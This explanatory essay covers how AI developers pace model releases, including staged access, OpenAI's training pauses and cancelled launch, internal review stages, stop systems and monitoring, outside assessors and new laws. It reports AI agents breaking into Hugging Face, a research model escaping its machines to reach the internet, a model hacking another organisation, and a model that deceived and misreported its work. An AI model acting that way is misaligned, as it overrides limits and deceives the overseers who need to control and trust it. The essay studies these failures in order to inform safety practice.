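This is a strong argument for giving defenders early access, but a weak one for giving it to everyone. Companies already treat these groups differently. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic restricts the version with fewer safeguards to organisations it has vetted. Google has a similar programme, Fairwind, for trusted defenders. The safeguards on Anthropic's public version mostly block dangerous topics, so they do little to stop an agent from deleting a customer's records during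 an ordinary coding job. Defenders also need protection from this kind of accident, because an agent needs broad access to their systems to spend several days searching for weaknesses.

Quick releases can also mean smaller steps, which are easier to understand and correct than a year's worth of changes released at once. If a new model differs only slightly from the last, most of what people have learned about the earlier model still applies, and a new fault probably comes from one of a few recent changes.

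Models released only weeks apart have sometimes differed greatly in capability. Claude Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Claude Fable 5.1. By Anthropic's figures, it scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of complete freelance projects, up from 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, and 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, up from 32.4%.

A change that looks small in a short test can also have a large effect in a long run. Suppose a new model gets 99.95% of its actions right instead of 99.9%, and neither model repairs its mistakes. The table shows each model's chance of finishing a run without a mistake.

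| Length of run | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 actions | 90% | 95% |
| 3,000 actions | 5% | 22% |

The new model looks like a modest improvement in the short test, but it succeeds more than four times as often in the weekend job. That may persuade many more programmers to leave it running unsupervised over the weekend. The company would then see a sudden rise in unsupervised use that it had no reason to expect from its short tests.

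Developers can correct a release easily, at least technically, while customers rent the model over the internet. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, following a US government directive, and restored it on 1 July. But withdrawing a model can't undo the harm it has already done. At 10,000 runs a day and 3,000 actions a run, agents would take 90 million actions in three days.

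Finally, Anthropic points out that an unreleased model can still do harm. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, which supports this point. Internal agents can also have wider access and fewer safeguards than released ones, with no outsiders to notice their failures.

But releasing a model doesn't remove those internal risks. The company's staff go on using it, and customers add their own runs. If 500 employees each start one long job every working day and customers start 10,000, the release multiplies the number of runs by 21. Outside scrutiny might make up for this if it led to quick repairs, but a company can get some of that scrutiny by inviting researchers in, as Anthropic did with METR. The argument does show that cancelling a launch isn't enough if employees still let the model run unsupervised every weekend.

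## Ways of matching release to what is known about a model

A developer has options between releasing a model to everyone and cancelling the launch. It can start with a few customers, pause work for two weeks to find out what went wrong, or let outsiders examine the model during development. Each step is worthwhile if people learn enough about the model from it to justify the delay.

### A few customers first

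In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. The company restricted access citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

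The two months gave defenders a head start and gave Anthropic time to build safeguards against misuse, but the company probably learned much less about ordinary unsupervised work. If 50 such organisations each did ten long runs a day for 60 days, they would complete 30,000 runs. If somebody checked every run and found no harm, a rate of harm above 0.01% would be unlikely, but only for security work supervised by specialists. The estimate would not cover a programmer who leaves an agent running unattended over the weekend.

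A developer would learn more about long runs by choosing a varied first group of customers. It might include a bank, a small web design firm and a university laboratory, each willing to share its records and report failures. These customers would take most of the risk, so the developer should probably pay them or charge them less.

### OpenAI's pauses and its dropped release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its next model, Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that every earlier model had been at High or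 below, and that OpenAI halted any work on Astra that didn't meet the stricter controls.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, citing Astra's abilities and the July attack on Hugging Face. It used the time to isolate its research machines more strongly and monitor more runs. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller ones to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

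OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. The weeks of extra work settled whether the model was capable enough to meet the threshold, but they were too short to show how it would behave over tens of thousands of long runs.

Anthropic didn't pause. It argued that its guardrails already prevented the misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That same month, Anthropic discovered the January break-in, which is a reason to doubt its argument, although its guardrails may have improved since January.

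OpenAI's second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. A research model had gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI investigated the cause and added two independent barriers before resuming, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The August pause didn't make it impossible for agents to get out of the research machines, since one escaped in September. But OpenAI's monitoring caught that escape within 15 minutes, whereas the company learned of the July break-in a week after it happened. This is some evidence that the August work made OpenAI safer, though the company might have been able to improve its monitoring without stopping training.

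In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model built for harder tasks with less human help. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". These failings would hurt the weekend programmer, who needs an agent that keeps to its permissions and gives an honest report on Sunday.

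OpenAI kept releasing other models. Its *Safety* page lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation became public. That may be enough time to train away the failures that the tests had found. But in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on those tests doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. Results from new, long tasks that nobody had used in training would be a good answer to this concern.

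Outsiders also can't judge how strict the standard was. OpenAI's decision shows that its tests can stop a launch, but the company wrote the tests, chose the standard and graded the result itself.

### Reviews between research, staff use and release

On 18 November OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* how it now handles a model from training to release. The stages are research, use by staff and public release, and a model has to pass a safety review before moving from one to the next. The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

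During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust good training alone to prevent harm. Its research models haven't finished their safety training, and researchers sometimes use them in far larger teams than any customer would, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. Once staff start using a model, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests how the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying earlier coding work. Before a public release, it reviews the alerts from staff use, and outsiders also test its most capable models.

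The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff in the spring or early summer is the best available test of this approach. The model had become worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, so OpenAI trained it to remember them. OpenAI also based new tests on the failures, and improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

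That is encouraging, but OpenAI had no comparison group, and a few weeks of limited use can't rule out a rare failure. The safeguards also helped only where the company applied them. In the same month, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and the company later acknowledged that it had not monitored every run that used tools.

Catching a problem helps only if somebody can stop the run. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also halts if the system itself fails. The system doesn't depend on each researcher having written a way to stop the program into its code.

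The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job. In August, OpenAI told staff to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts was a false alarm. In September, stopping the run took two and a half hours. The table shows how many actions 1,000 agents would take in each of these periods if each worked at the weekend agent's pace of 100 actions an hour.

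| Period | Actions by 1,000 agents |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | about 1,000 |
| 30 minutes | 50,000 |
| 2.5 hours | 250,000 |

Even with the new system, nearly all the damage could happen while people are deciding how to respond. OpenAI therefore now stops a research job automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This will sometimes interrupt good work, but a stopped training run can usually resume.

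OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the runs it covers. A spokesperson said the company wouldn't pass the added cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

OpenAI wants to eventually base these reviews on safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

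A safety case for the weekend job might start with the claim that the agent can't damage the bank's customer records. The evidence would be that its machine has no connection to them, which anyone can check. A second claim, that the agent won't weaken the tests to make them pass, would need evidence from similar long runs, which the programmer may not have. Writing the argument down would reveal any such gap before Friday evening. METR staff did something similar in September for a simple monitor, setting out the claims that would have to be true for the monitor to work, the evidence for each and the remaining gaps.

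A weak argument for releasing a model can win approval if whoever judges it wants the model released. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Those leaders face pressure from competitors and investors.

### Outside assessors

Outside evaluators have less reason to hurry than the company does, and they can learn much more from its records than from a few days with a finished model. On 16 November OpenAI announced that it was giving four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, access from inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

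These rules matter because an assessor that annoys a company may not be invited back. Companies could quietly drop out of METR's four-company study, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's later assessment. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how a company monitors its agents might help somebody evade the monitoring. But a company could always let assessors publish their overall conclusion and a list of the kinds of evidence they asked for and didn't get, so that readers would know how much they were taking on trust.

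Outside testing can also cause accidents. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports one that Meta disclosed in early August. An independent testing company set up a test incorrectly, and a model Meta was developing then hacked another organisation's system. Outside testers therefore need to isolate and monitor unreleased models just as developers do.

Governments could appoint the assessors instead. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for the United States, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on federal supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. Government agencies would define levels of hazard and the safeguards required at each. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices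 for managing risk, but says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

### What organisations that use agents can do

The bank in the invented example has no influence over any of this, but it can still decide how much to entrust to a new model. It can begin with short runs and few permissions, and extend both as the agent builds a good record.

That record has to be surprisingly long. Suppose the agent has taken n actions without a serious mistake. Using the same 95% standard as before, the chance of at least one serious mistake in a 3,000-action weekend job could still be as high as:

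1 − 0.05^(3,000/n)

| Clean actions so far | Equivalent in weekend jobs | Highest chance of a serious mistake not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 175,000 | 58 | 5% |
| 900,000 | 300 | 1% |

One clean weekend is therefore very weak evidence that the next will be clean. A programmer working alone would need more than a year of clean weekends to get the figure down to 5%. In that time, Anthropic would have released nine more models at its average of one every 44 days. Ten programmers who pooled their records could reach 5% in six weekends, which is about the time between two releases. At least some of the records should come from long runs, in case actions late in a run are riskier.

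For most organisations, then, a good record can't be the main reason to leave an agent unsupervised. It is usually easier to limit the damage its mistakes can do. If the agent works on a copy of the program and saves every version, the worst result of a failed weekend run is that the programmer throws the work away. The bank might accept a 26% chance of losing a weekend's work, but not of losing its customer records.

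Steps where a mistake would still be serious should wait for a person to review them. In the weekend job, these would include connecting the new program to live data and deleting the old one. The best time for a check is just before such a step, when the reviewer has one clear decision to make. Similarly, OpenAI by default requires staff who use its coding agent to run a tool that looks for risky actions and returns them to the user.

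There is little direct evidence that organisations with such rules suffer less harm. Serious accidents are so rare that a fair comparison of similar teams with and without the rules would need a very large number of runs. The indirect evidence is better. ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness greatly reduced break-ins in OpenAI's test, and Lemkin lost a live database because the agent had access to it. Human programmers also ordinarily keep copies separate from live systems, so a company that already does this would have little extra work to do.

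### What the laws require

Three sets of rules now cover the largest developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its most demanding requirements apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the technology site TensorFeed. New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show they comply with the AI Act.

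| | Testing | Use inside the company | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and, before release, a summary of risk assessments | Send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Cover internal use in the framework | Within 72 hours |
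| EU Code | Test the model, normally with outside evaluators, and report to the EU's AI Office | Assess risks during development of models meant for the EU market | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The American laws mainly make companies document what they do and report serious failures. Neither law specifies how long a test run must be. A developer could comply with SB 53 by running thousands of ten-minute tests and describing them honestly, but customers would still know little about how the agent behaves in a 30-hour run.

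The laws also concentrate on catastrophes. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. An agent that wiped a small bank's records would fall far below that threshold. SB 53's list of reportable incidents likewise centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and companies report these incidents to the state, not the public. Less serious failures, which are much more common and could give early warning, are mostly left to the company's discretion.

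SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the developers it regulates most heavily. A company that would lose weeks of sales by delaying a model has more to fear from bad publicity than from a fine.

The EU's rules are more demanding, but they can be slow. According to Blockport, OpenAI has committed to reconsider its EU reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if a model's abilities change. At Anthropic's recent pace, a company would release about four newer models in six months.

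### Lawsuits, declarations and calls to withdraw models

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (November 2026). A lawsuit comes too late to prevent the harm, but it can force a company to hand over records it would never have published. If California wins, other developers would have a financial reason to strengthen their safeguards before an accident. They might also become more reluctant to record their doubts about a model or voluntarily disclose small incidents, which would make models harder to understand.

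A week earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026), the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Shared alerts could still be useful, because a fault in one company's test environment may well exist in another's.

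US Senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI to reconsider its release of GPT-6 Astra. After the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, he welcomed the decision but complained that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing" (lamplighter, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*). US lawmakers have also been working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

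Withdrawing a model protects customers at once, but they lose all its uses, most of which are harmless. Nobody learns much more about the model either, and the developer's staff can go on using it. A developer could instead block only open-ended work, for example by making agents stop after 300 actions until a person approves more. The weekend agent would then stop at nine on Friday evening, and the programmer would have to approve its work nine times to get it finished. This limit would suit a risky new model for its first few weeks, but it would be hard to enforce on customers who build their own harness, because they could write a script that approves everything.

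Critics of voluntary measures want governments to decide when a model is ready. Denis Newman-Griffis, a specialist in AI for health at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) also calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a debate on whether to forbid the most dangerous capabilities.

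Others worry that strict rules would favour the companies that can best afford them. Using a fifth more computing for monitoring would burden a small developer more than OpenAI, and Barez fears that large companies could capture regulation for their own benefit. SB 53 partly avoids this by placing its heaviest duties on the largest companies, though a smaller company's model can do just as much damage to a customer's database. Rules in one country may also help developers elsewhere, who could release sooner. But when a rule binds all the leading companies in a market, each loses much less by waiting.

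The objection that testing would take too long seems weaker for the biggest releases. If a government agency had tested each of the past year's 20 main releases for 30 days, it would have been testing between one and two models at a time, on average. Thirty days of testing wouldn't reveal every fault that appears in long use, but it would allow several rounds of 30-hour runs and time to review the results.
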